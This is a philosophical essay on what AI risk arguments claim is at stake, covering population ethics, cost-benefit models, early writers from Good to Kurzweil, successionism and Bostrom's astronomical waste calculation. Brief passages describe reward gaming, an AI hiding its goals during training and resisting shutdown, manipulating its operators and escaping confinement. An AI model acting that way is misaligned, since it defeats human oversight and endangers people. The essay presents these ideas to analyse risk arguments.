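# Cosmic stakes and human survival in the founding texts of AI risk

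## Three things an AI risk argument can say we stand to lose

Since the 1960s, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that machines more intelligent than people could endanger the people who build them. Such a machine is usually called a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in practically all domains. Writers who warn about superintelligence tend to agree that humans might lose control of it, but they differ, often without saying so, about what is at stake. Some count the deaths of people now alive, some fear human extinction, and others have in mind the loss of a future civilisation that might have spread across the galaxies.

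An AI risk argument has three parts. The risk premise is that advanced AI may escape human control. The stakes premise is a claim about what we lose if it does. The practical conclusion is a recommendation, such as more safety research, slower development or a complete stop. People often mistake an objection to one part for an objection to another. Someone who finds talk of galactic civilisations absurd has rejected one version of the stakes premise, but has not addressed whether a clever machine would let its operators switch it off.

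### The risk premise

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley sketch the risk premise without mentioning future generations. Developers train an AI system with a reward function, which scores the system's outputs, and an algorithm that adjusts the system towards higher scores. Writing human intentions into such a function has proved extremely difficult. One system paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another learned a video game in which the goal was a coin at the right-hand end of the stage, and when the coin was placed elsewhere, the system still went as far right as it could. Developers can correct systems like these, but a much more capable one could learn that letting people turn it off or modify it is a poor way of achieving its goal. It would then have reason to perform well in training and hide its goal until AI systems together had the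 power to defeat any human response. Alignment is the work of preventing this by making AI systems pursue what their makers, or humanity, intend.

Estimates of the danger vary, and all of them are judgements, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to compute a frequency. Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of 10% over the next century. Ord multiplied a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley call the AI figures the most speculative of those they use, and point out that researchers in an earlier survey gave very different answers when questions were worded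 slightly differently.

### Lives, humankind and the cosmos

Writers on AI risk usually mention the deaths of people now alive and the end of humankind together, because a machine that ended humankind would presumably do it by killing people. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) separates the two with a thought experiment in which we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life. Nobody dies early or is wronged against their will, and human history ends with the last death. Anyone who thinks this ending is bad cares about the continuation of humankind in addition to the lives of the people in it now.

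Parfit did think so, because of what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years, "here and elsewhere in our galaxy". That reason already goes beyond the second stake to the third. Many people would stop at the second. They want grandchildren, or they want the sciences and arts to go on, or they would hate to belong to the generation that broke a very long chain, and none of these wishes depends on settling another planet. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) cites philosophers who have argued that early extinction might be enormously bad for reasons unrelated to the sum of welfare.

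The third stake is the value of a cosmic future. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom describes how one might begin. Machines travel to a planet, build a factory there and launch copies of themselves towards other stars, until a sphere of technology is growing outwards from Earth at a significant fraction of the speed of light. The kinds of lives inside the sphere, "if any", would depend on how the process started. If the lives are good, there could be so many of them that Earth's present population would be negligible by comparison.

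*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a case that shows how this differs from wanting humankind to continue. A hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose. All of them are wonderfully happy, war is gone and nature is restored. The paper reports a common-sense intuition that no possible future is good enough to justify giving this one up for a 0.1% chance of reaching it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Someone with that intuition wants humankind to go on and to go well, and puts little weight on the unused galaxies, but anyone who adds up happy lives without limit will think that a civilisation of this size has forgone nearly all the good it could have achieved.

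### Extinction and existential risk

"Existential risk" has a technical meaning that differs from "risk of extinction", although journalists and politicians often use it to mean only that. In *Existential Risks*, the 2002 paper that introduced the idea, Bostrom applied the term to threats that could cause our extinction or destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. In *The Future of Humanity*, he defined an existential disaster as one that makes such life extinct or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. The later definition does not mention *Homo sapiens*, and a disaster can meet its second condition without killing anyone.

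Extinction can happen without existential catastrophe. Suppose machines replace human beings, and the machines are intelligent, have feelings and flourish for millions of years. Greaves argues that this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, because the successors have intelligence and sentience, the two properties that in her account made humans matter more than other species. She adds in a note that even machines without feelings might be enough, if they went on to create large numbers of other beings who fared well. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, imagines humans slowly evolving into a species that is better than us on any uncontroversial measure. *Homo sapiens* would then have died out, so a definition that equates existential risk with human extinction would count this good outcome as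 a disaster.

Greaves judges the outcome, which could have come about in different ways. If the machines replaced humans by killing everyone, the people alive at the time lost everything they had, whatever the next million years were like.

An existential catastrophe can also happen without extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a misaligned superintelligence that disempowers humanity and builds a future of almost no value, but chooses to conserve the human species much as we conserve giant pandas. Nobody has to die in this case, and the species may even be in good health, but humans never again decide anything important. Greaves gives a similar case without AI, in which a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world and most people who ever live have wretched lives under it.

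Concern for the far future supports work on AI alignment only when combined with a further claim about what AI would do with that future. *Beyond Existential Risk* observes that if the only thing we could do with lasting effect were to help human-originating civilisation survive, there would be no case for working on alignment, because an AI takeover that killed every human would still leave a civilisation of human origin. The paper rejects that premise. It expects AI to be able to fix values and institutions in place for as long as intelligent life lasts, so it matters a great deal which values those are.

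### Which people count

How bad extinction is depends partly on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many. According to the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains. In an example from the introductory article *Population Ethics*, a world of 100 people at a well-being level of 10 is as good as a world of 200 people at level 5, since both contain 1,000 units. Adding a happy person makes the world better, just as making an existing person happier does. On this view, extinction prevents all the happy lives that would have followed, and if humanity could have lasted for billions of years, losing those lives is far worse than the deaths themselves.

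According to the person-affecting view, what matters is the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway, and failing to create a happy person is no loss. Narveson later summarized the main point of his first paper on the subject, from 1967, as the claim that utilitarianism commits us to making people happy but not to making happy people. Extinction is still terrible on this view if it involves killing, because death is bad for those who die, but the absence of people who would have been born later does not make it worse.

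Each view has a well-known difficulty, and philosophers have not settled the matter. The total view implies that some enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are splendid, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. He used the case of Clare to challenge the person-affecting view. If she conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that kills at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait, yet conceiving now would be worse for no one, since the first child would have a life worth living and would otherwise never exist. Parfit thought such cases refuted the narrow form of the person-affecting view discussed here, and in his last paper he came to favour a wider form.

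Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines a strong form, on which the most important feature of today's most important decisions is how they affect the long-term future. The total view is one basis for longtermism, but according to the paper, many other moral views also support it, so refuting the total view would not be enough to refute longtermism.

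### The modest case in numbers

About 8 billion people are alive. Suppose that advanced AI has a 1% chance of killing all of them:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths.

"Expected" here means probability multiplied by size. A 1% risk is a one-in-a-hundred chance that everybody dies, and expected deaths let us compare that risk with ordinary harms. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people worldwide by the count Jones uses, so a 1% risk equals about eleven such pandemics in expected deaths. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation. The calculation leaves out unborn people, so someone who holds the person-affecting view can accept every step.

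This argument depends heavily on the 1% figure. If the true risk is one in a million, the expected death toll falls to 8,000, and AI becomes one moderate hazard among many. If a cosmic future is at stake, even a one-in-a-million risk might outweigh everything else. Anyone who gives up the cosmic stakes therefore has to defend the risk premise more carefully.

### Deleting the cosmic claims

One way to test an AI risk argument is to remove every claim about the value of a cosmic future and see which conclusions still follow from the remaining claims. A stricter version also removes claims about the value of humanity's continuation, so that only people now alive count.

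Jones runs the harsher version in algebra. He asks what share *s* of national income a purely selfish population should spend on reducing the risk, and arrives at

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*,

where *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk itself, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, and consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so *V* is roughly 180. With *η* at 0.01 and *δ* at 1%, the right-hand side comes to 1.8%. Future generations can enter only as an extra term added to the value of life, and Jones sets that term to zero. In his fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is still worthwhile in most scenarios. It fails where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. The number to doubt is *η*, for which he offers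 nothing firmer than plausibility.

Shulman and Thornley do the same with the cost-benefit rules that American agencies already use. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, and after a steep discount for the delay, the benefit is $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. The benefit exceeds the cost, so the package passes. The weak point is again the assumed reduction, which they defend as a low bar but do not derive. The calculation also covers three dangers, and AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so it does not show the benefit of AI work alone.

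Some conclusions depend on the premise that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. Shulman and Thornley object that the best-known longtermist argument, which relies on this premise, implies that governments should impose extreme sacrifices on the living for tiny reductions in risk, for instance by building underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Without the premise, the case for spending on that scale fails, though the case for research funding can remain. A longtermist can also keep the premise and resist the demand by holding that there are limits to what a state may force people to give up. Deleting a claim to test what depends on it does not show that the claim is false.

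The test identifies logical dependence, where the conclusion needs the premise. An argument can also depend on a claim motivationally, if the claim moved the author to make it, or historically, if the idea came from people who believed the claim. These relations look similar to logical dependence but require different evidence. Jones credits Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, with making the case that the risk deserves serious concern, and then assigns future generations a value of zero. His argument draws on that literature but doesn't logically depend on its cosmic claims. Shulman and Thornley address their chapter to longtermists, and recommend cost-benefit analysis to them because it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. A reader could fairly suspect a longtermist motive there, but the calculations would give the same result without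 one.

If a critic shows that a safety researcher hopes for a galactic civilisation, that motive may be a reason to recheck the researcher's probability estimates, or to ask what the researcher would do if the interests of living people and future generations conflicted. It doesn't change the calculation that 1% of 8 billion is 80 million. Defenders can make the reverse mistake if they show that the case for safety research works without cosmic claims and then infer that such claims played no part in starting the research.

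## Whether humans or their machine successors must survive, from Good to Kurzweil

Anyone who counts expected deaths assumes that the survivors who matter are human. Not all early writers on superintelligence agreed. Some would call an outcome good only if people survived, while others were content for machines to carry on alone if they were in some sense our descendants. Few started their arguments from the prospect of spreading through the galaxies, and those who ended with it drew opposite conclusions about what should happen to humans.

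### Good's change of mind

Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. In December 1958 he lectured at an IBM laboratory on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. The printed text, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is mostly about neurons, but near the end Good supposed that somebody had built a machine, for perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would follow, machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Whether this led to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

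The stake here is the human race, and Good does not mention later generations or other planets. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to some critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers because they would slow this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

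Good no longer mentions extermination in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the essay he published three years later, in 1962. He describes a machine whose latent intelligence rises from that of a small lizard to that of a baby Newton. Its makers then educate it and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. This leads to overpopulation, because medicine has eliminated disease, and unemployment, because cheap robots do the work. Good expected the machines to advise on both problems. He did see a danger that rival machines would come into conflict, and proposed that there should eventually be only one, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought the machines would presumably hold a summit conference and decide to connect themselves together. It's hard to know how seriously he meant this (his guess for the date was 1978),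 but he was at least willing to imagine that machines would end rivalry between states.

Good's famous paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) began: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." "Ultraintelligent" was his word for superintelligent. Such a machine would surpass us at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could build better machines, which could build better ones still. He called this process an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

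Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage usually omit both the opening sentence and the proviso. The proviso is odd because it has humans switch the machine on first and then learn from it how to control it. But we could trust the machine's explanation only if it were already docile, which is what we wanted to secure.

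Good also tried to estimate what the machine would be worth. An economist had put John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much, for a machine that would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would invest more than a "millikeynes", about £100 million, before seeing the machine work. A megakeynes is a billion times a millikeynes, so an investment of that size would break even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

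Good admitted, however, that the sign of the value was uncertain, because the human race might instead become redundant. This seriously weakens his calculation, since a tiny chance of an enormous gain justifies the spending only if the same spending doesn't create a comparable chance of an enormous loss. Good also didn't explain what would destroy humanity if it built no machine, or built one late. He mentioned only problems created by "microbes and men". Barrat fills this gap with the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, which is plausible for the early 1960s but is Barrat's reconstruction. The paper also gives no argument for why the machine had to be built "early".

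By 1970 the danger had become more prominent in Good's writing. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with it. lukeprog (2012) includes some of the paper's best passages in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments posted on the forum LessWrong. In one, Good explains that an off switch would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, prefer older men who had no fear of losing their jobs, and eventually replace them with robots.

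If unconscious machines replaced humanity, Good wrote, their complex society would be a "zombie world" with nobody there to be interested in it. He gave that world a utility of zero and ranked it above many human societies, in which a few people had lived in luxury and most in misery, because he thought the utility of those societies was negative. So for him a future was good only if somebody was conscious and had a life worth having, and human survival was not good in itself. The ranking follows the total view, in which a sum of zero is better than a negative one. Someone with a person-affecting view would ask instead how the takeover affected the people alive at the time.

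In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good, then 82, its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Barrat later got a copy from Good's assistant and published part of it in *Our Final Invention*. In it, Good quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, attributed it to the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". He thought that we were lemmings and that international competition meant we could not prevent the machines from taking over.

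The same stake had now supported haste and alarm. A little algebra shows how that is possible. Write *V* for the value of human survival, *p* for the chance that humans survive if they build the machine early, and *q* for their chance if they don't. Building early is the better bet when

*p* × *V* > *q* × *V*,

and *V* cancels, leaving *p* > *q*. In 1965 Good thought *p* was larger, and by 1998 he suspected it was smaller. Making *V* bigger, by adding unborn generations or inhabited galaxies, would not have changed his mind in either year, though it would have raised the price worth paying for a small improvement in the odds. (The cancellation fails if the machine also changes how good survival would be.) What had changed was his opinion of rival states. The note is only a few lines long and gives no argument beyond competition, so we can take it as good evidence of what Good believed and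 very weak evidence about the risk itself.

### Vinge and the scarier possibilities

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, started from competition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He asked whether events could be guided "so that we may survive". He called the point at which our old models of the world stop working the Singularity, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had understood runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would be no more our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

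Vinge thought nobody could prevent the Singularity if it was technically possible. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it merely ensures that someone else will develop it first. He believed this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. His argument does not support so strong a claim. A government that was certain the next machine would kill its own citizens would gain nothing by building it before its rivals did. The race would continue only if each competitor thought it might be spared, or feared its rivals more than the machine. Those conditions may well hold, but they depend on what governments believe, which can change.

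Vinge also rejected confinement, using a thought experiment. In the revised text, published as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), you are locked in your house with a narrow channel of communication to your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do. You could do ten years of planning in a little over five minutes of their time, and Vinge thought you would surely find a way out. He expected the machine's mind to be better as well as faster. He compared the difference in quality to that between a human and a dog, whose mind might never arrive at a human insight even if it ran at great speed. He also argued that any built-in rules strict enough to make the machine safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and that competition would favour the dangerous model. Here too he assumed the size of the handicap without estimating it.

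Vinge thought the world after the Singularity could be "pretty bad". Physical extinction was "one possibility", and perhaps not the scariest. He drew an analogy with the different ways we treat animals. A world run by superhuman minds would still have plenty of work for minds of about human ability, inside devices or as parts of larger intelligences. Some of these minds might be very like us, but with a single-minded dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. Even if none of them were flesh-and-blood humans, they might be the nearest thing to humans left. If the only criterion were the survival of something like us, this outcome would count as a success.

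In Vinge's best case, humans would "become their own successors" by enlarging their own minds, and their memory of their origins would soften whatever injustice occurred. Those who chose to stay as they were could expect kind treatment, perhaps even the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Everyone might live as long as the universe could be made to last.

Vinge then raised a problem with this brightest of futures. He argued that a mind that never grows cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating loop of tape. A mind that does grow will one day look back on the person it started as, and Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling it could have with that person. Even though nobody has died at any point, it's no longer clear who has survived. Good met the same difficulty with the species as a whole, and here it arises within a single life. Vinge conceded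 that, from one angle, this future looks a lot like his worst one.

His recommendations were modest. He hoped that small, early choices could influence the outcome, and he wanted more research on intelligence amplification, meaning tools and interfaces that make people more capable. He had expected this to be the safer approach but found he could not promise that it was. Amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and a creature designed from scratch might be kinder than one descended from animals with fangs and claws. He also suggested that the new era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil. If that were entirely true, trying to influence the outcome would be pointless. He seems not to have fully believed it, since he went on to look for ethics that might still apply.

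In the paper, Vinge mentions galactic empires only as something science-fiction writers could no longer imagine with confidence, and his argument does not depend on them.

### Machines as our children

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, saw the end of the human era as something like a birth. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* describes him building robots as a child and later helping to design planetary rovers for NASA. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec foresaw a "postbiological" world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he insisted that we were not headed for oblivion. The writer Brad Leithauser's aptly titled review of the book, *No Loyalty to DNA*, explained that Moravec was adding a branch to the tree of life, and that the division between organic and inorganic life would go deeper than the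 one between plants and animals.

One of Moravec's defences of this view is an argument for haste. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, he grants that intelligent machines threaten our existence and asks why we should rush to build them. He answers that a natural disaster will otherwise destroy us, such as a deadly virus, an asteroid strike or the expansion of the sun. Larger disasters are rarer, he argues, and a bigger, more competent culture can survive larger ones, so a culture that grows fast enough has a real chance of lasting forever.

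The mathematics of that last step is sound. Suppose that the risk of destruction is 10% in every century. The chance of surviving fifty centuries is 0.9 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about half of one per cent, and it goes on shrinking towards zero. Now suppose that growth halves the risk each century, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The chance of surviving every century there will ever be is

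0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

The numbers and the halving are only illustrations, but they show what Moravec was trying to achieve. They also show that he left out any risk from the growth itself.

Moravec's argument is the same one Good made in 1965, except that Moravec wanted the machine so that human culture would survive, rather than humanity itself. Because machines can inherit a culture, a takeover that ends humanity may be how Moravec's plan succeeds, though it would mean the complete failure of Good's.

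Moravec argued that machines would carry on our culture because they would inherit our knowledge and abilities, which he thought had long mattered more to human history than our genes. In *Robot* (1999) he compared us to parents who give their children every advantage and then step aside. He expected automated industry to support humans in a comfortable retirement, while machines beyond the reach of Earth's laws competed, evolved and spread through space as a vast mind. He thought people could join them, because he saw a person as a pattern that might run on other hardware.

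Comparing humans to parents and machines to their children makes replacing humans sound better than it is. Parents would die anyway, and their children do not normally hasten their deaths. If machines displace people who would otherwise have gone on living and having children of their own, calling the machines "progeny" does not help those people. The machines might also know everything we knew but feel nothing, as in Good's zombie world, and would then resemble a library more than a child.

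Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor, avoided the problem by denying that anyone would be replaced. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) divides history into six epochs, the first four being physics and chemistry, life, brains, and technology. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with its technology, and Kurzweil put the Singularity at 2045. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises the matter and energy around it for computation, until the universe "wakes up". He held that the resulting civilisation would still be human even when nearly all its thinking was nonbiological, because it would have grown out of us and would include us.

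Humans survive in Kurzweil's account partly because he counts people who merge with machines as human. That definition leaves open whether everybody gets to merge, what happens to those who refuse, and whether Vinge's enlarged mind is still the same person. The waking universe is the most openly cosmic idea in any of these books, yet most of what Kurzweil wanted people to do about technology in the meantime, such as curing diseases, slowing ageing and preparing defences against engineered viruses, makes sense to someone who cares only about the next eighty years.

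Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who tried to build artificial brains, introduced the Cosmists in *The Artilect War* (2005). They want to build "artilects", artificial intellects far superior to ours, even at the risk of human extinction, because they consider creating godlike beings more important than the fate of one species on one small planet. Their opponents, the Terrans, consider any such risk intolerable. De Garis expected a war between the two sides that would kill billions. He thought it would start before artilects existed, because the Terrans would have to strike while they still could. He wrote the book to warn people about this war, but admitted that he was a Cosmist at heart.

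Cosmists argue that the best outcome is the one with the greatest minds in it, that artilects would be incomparably greater than human minds, and that this gain is worth the risk of losing humanity. The first step is close to a claim that people use to argue for protecting humanity. Those who think extinction would be terrible because it would forfeit a magnificent future among the stars are also counting on what later minds would achieve. They disagree with Cosmists about whether machines would achieve it. If machines can carry on everything valuable, the possibility of that future is a reason to let them, but if they would fill the galaxies with something worthless, it is a reason to keep them under control.

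Without the cosmic premise, therefore, the Cosmist has nothing to weigh against eight billion lives, while the Terran's argument is unaffected because it never depended on that premise.

### Two refusals

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made something like the Terran case before de Garis's book appeared, though his version did not involve a war. His essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* appeared in *Wired* in 2000, after he had met Kurzweil and read Kurzweil and Moravec. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might require little beyond knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large protected facilities. The products of these newer technologies could also copy themselves, so a single accident or malicious person might do unlimited damage. He concluded that we should give up some lines of research, which he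 called relinquishment.

Joy also did not believe that robots would be our children in any sense, and he doubted that a person copied into a machine would still be that person, or human at all. For him, the people who had to survive were those already living and the children they would raise. Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near* that relinquishment on such a scale would require a totalitarian state to enforce it, and would push the work underground and leave responsible researchers with no defences ready. The two men largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether anyone could stop the work, which had been Vinge's question. Joy hoped that people could, but he had no developed plan for it.

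Eliezer Yudkowsky was rejecting a view he had once held himself. In 1996, as a teenager, he published the essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which urged readers to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible. He had no special attachment to the human species. Over the next few years he worked out an argument for building superintelligence. If objective value exists, he reasoned, a superintelligence will be better than we are at finding it, and will act on it. If it doesn't exist, nothing we do matters. Either way, we should build the machine. By this reasoning, humans would have no grounds to object if the machine found that they ought not to continue.

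The weakness in this argument is that a mind may be able to work out what humans mean by "good" yet have no inclination to do it. Yudkowsky began to hedge in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which discussed how to design a machine's goals so that it would be benevolent. In a series of autobiographical posts in 2008, he repudiated the old argument completely. He now held that a machine would not become moral by itself, however intelligent it was, and that his earlier plan could have killed everyone. He went on to argue that a future that inherited nothing from human values would contain almost nothing worth having.

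Yudkowsky still thought the future of the cosmos was at stake. He had expected a superintelligence to fill that future with value whatever happened to humans, but came to expect that a carelessly built one would fill it with worthless things. The size of the stakes, which had first made him want to move fast, now made him extremely cautious. Like Good, he changed his opinion of machines but kept his goal. Good's goal was the survival of man, while Yudkowsky's allowed for descendants who were not biologically human, as long as they cared about the right things.

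### Worthy successors

The argument has spread beyond futurists. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans was inevitable. He gave four reasons: no single authority decides for everyone, researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

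If all four are true, something more intelligent than us will hold power, but it remains open whether that would be good. Vinge had made much the same prediction for much the same reasons, and it frightened him. Sutton needs a further premise to be cheerful about it. He sees the step from living things that copy themselves to entities that intelligent beings design as one of the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life, and thinks we should be proud to have brought it about. He added that it is up to us whether to regard these entities as part of humanity. That may be so, but regarding them that way would not protect us if they turned out to be hostile.

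The founding documents of effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, go further. Written under pseudonyms, they describe intelligence and life as physical processes that tend to capture and use more energy, and they disclaim any particular loyalty to biology. Many people who have since adopted the label mean only that technology should develop faster, with less regulation, and would be dismayed to hear that they had endorsed human extinction. People can resist a natural tendency, as they do when they dam rivers, and the documents give no more support than Sutton does for the step from "the universe tends towards this" to "we ought to help".

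Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur who writes about the far future of intelligence, has at least set a standard that a machine might fail. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It must be conscious, which rules out Good's zombie world, and it must keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. In June 2025 he gathered AI researchers and philosophers at a house in San Francisco to discuss the idea. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Google co-founder Larry Page held a related view.

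Critics have criticized both the idea and its popularity. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, argued in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that such views spread because they help the people who hold them. People who build a technology that might end humanity, but want to think well of themselves, face a painful conflict, and believing that our replacement would be good removes it. This is a good reason to be suspicious when people who build AI hold this belief, though it doesn't make the belief false.

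A more direct objection concerns the word "you" in Faggella's definition. Some people might gladly hand over the future, but the machine would inherit it from everyone, including those who refused. Moravec's parents step aside voluntarily, whereas an engineer who builds a successor makes other people step aside, and the successor's merits, however great, do not amount to consent. To override this objection, the successor's future must be worth more than the lives and wishes of the people it displaces, and only a premise about stakes on a cosmic or similar scale could support that claim.

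Even someone who accepts that premise has reason to go slowly, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious, and wrongly judging one conscious would leave the universe to Good's zombies. Faggella himself opposes a race to build such systems and wants international governance, because he thinks a race would probably produce an unworthy successor. He and a Terran could therefore support the same treaty until a machine met his standard for a worthy successor.

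## The astronomical waste calculation and its use in early AI risk papers

Moravec, Kurzweil and de Garis all imagined intelligence spreading beyond Earth and mostly described this as a destiny. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, treated it as an opportunity we are missing. Astronomical waste is the value lost while the resources of the cosmos go unused. Bostrom asked how many people could be living happily around other stars if we already had the technology to support them, and counted their absence as a loss that grows every second.

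Bostrom's main argument does not mention the danger from AI, so anyone who uses his figures in an argument about AI has to add the premise that AI is dangerous.

### Counting the missing lives

Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and takes it to contain about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by thirteen zeros). He borrows an estimate from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury that a planet-sized computer, built by advanced nanotechnology and powered by one star, could perform 10⁴² operations per second. He puts the processing power of a human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second or less. The supercluster could then run

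10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated human minds at once, since Bostrom thinks that simulating their surroundings would add little to the cost. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 10²⁹ lives per second.

The people in this calculation are software. Bostrom also gives a more cautious figure, which assumes that 10¹⁰ biological humans could live around an average star. That gives 10²³ people in the supercluster and a loss of over ten trillion (10¹³) lives per second, or about a hundred times the number of humans born so far (around 100 billion).

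Bostrom says that the exact numbers don't matter because they are so large, which is fair as a point about arithmetic. If each of the three inputs to the first calculation were wrong by a factor of a thousand in the unfavourable direction, the loss would still be 10²⁹ lives per century. He also rejects a higher estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, which assumed that a civilisation could use all the lost energy. He leaves out the rest of the universe because the larger the region, the less sure we can be that nobody else will have settled it first.

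"Loss" here means only that these people never exist, so someone who holds the person-affecting view can accept every number above and still deny that anything bad has happened.

### Why the figures favour safety over speed

Bostrom argues that making sure we colonise space at all matters more than doing it quickly. If colonisation begins one second sooner, 10²⁹ more people get to live, a benefit no ordinary charity could match. This seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom rejects that conclusion because far more lives would be lost if we never colonised anything than if we started late.

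To see why, let *T* be the number of years for which a civilisation could use the stars, and suppose that each year is equally valuable. A delay of *D* years loses a fraction *D*/*T* of the total. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point gains a fraction 0.01 of the total. The two balance when

*D* = 0.01 × *T*.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion years, *D* is ten million years, so Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. When success is far from certain, the acceptable delay is even longer, because a delay makes no difference in the futures where we fail anyway. He concludes that a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk.

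The number of stars doesn't affect this comparison. The answer would be the same for a civilisation that stayed on Earth for a billion years, and a delay of 10,000 years would still be justified for one that lasted a million years. So a utilitarian who values future lives would prefer safety to speed as long as the future is long. The number of stars does matter when safety is compared with a different cause, such as curing malaria, because their value then counts on only one side.

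The calculation also assumes that waiting is safe. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year. Ten years of waiting would then cancel the whole gain of one percentage point, so the acceptable delay falls from ten million years to ten. The acceptable length of a pause in AI development therefore depends mainly on the yearly risk from other dangers, and very little on the lifespan of galaxies.

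### The moral assumptions

Bostrom's argument depends on several claims about value. The good must be aggregative, meaning that one person's welfare does not count for less because many other people are also happy. Welfare must not lose value merely because it comes later. Creating a happy life must be good in itself. The future lives must also be worth living, which he calls a weak assumption because people commonly think most lives today already are.

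Bostrom relaxes some of these claims. Welfare need not consist of pleasure or satisfied desires. It could include noble character, meaningful relationships or the appreciation of beauty. Aggregation need not be perfect either. If diversity is part of what makes a world good, the billionth planet may add less of it than the second did. His argument requires only that some significant component of the good keep adding up.

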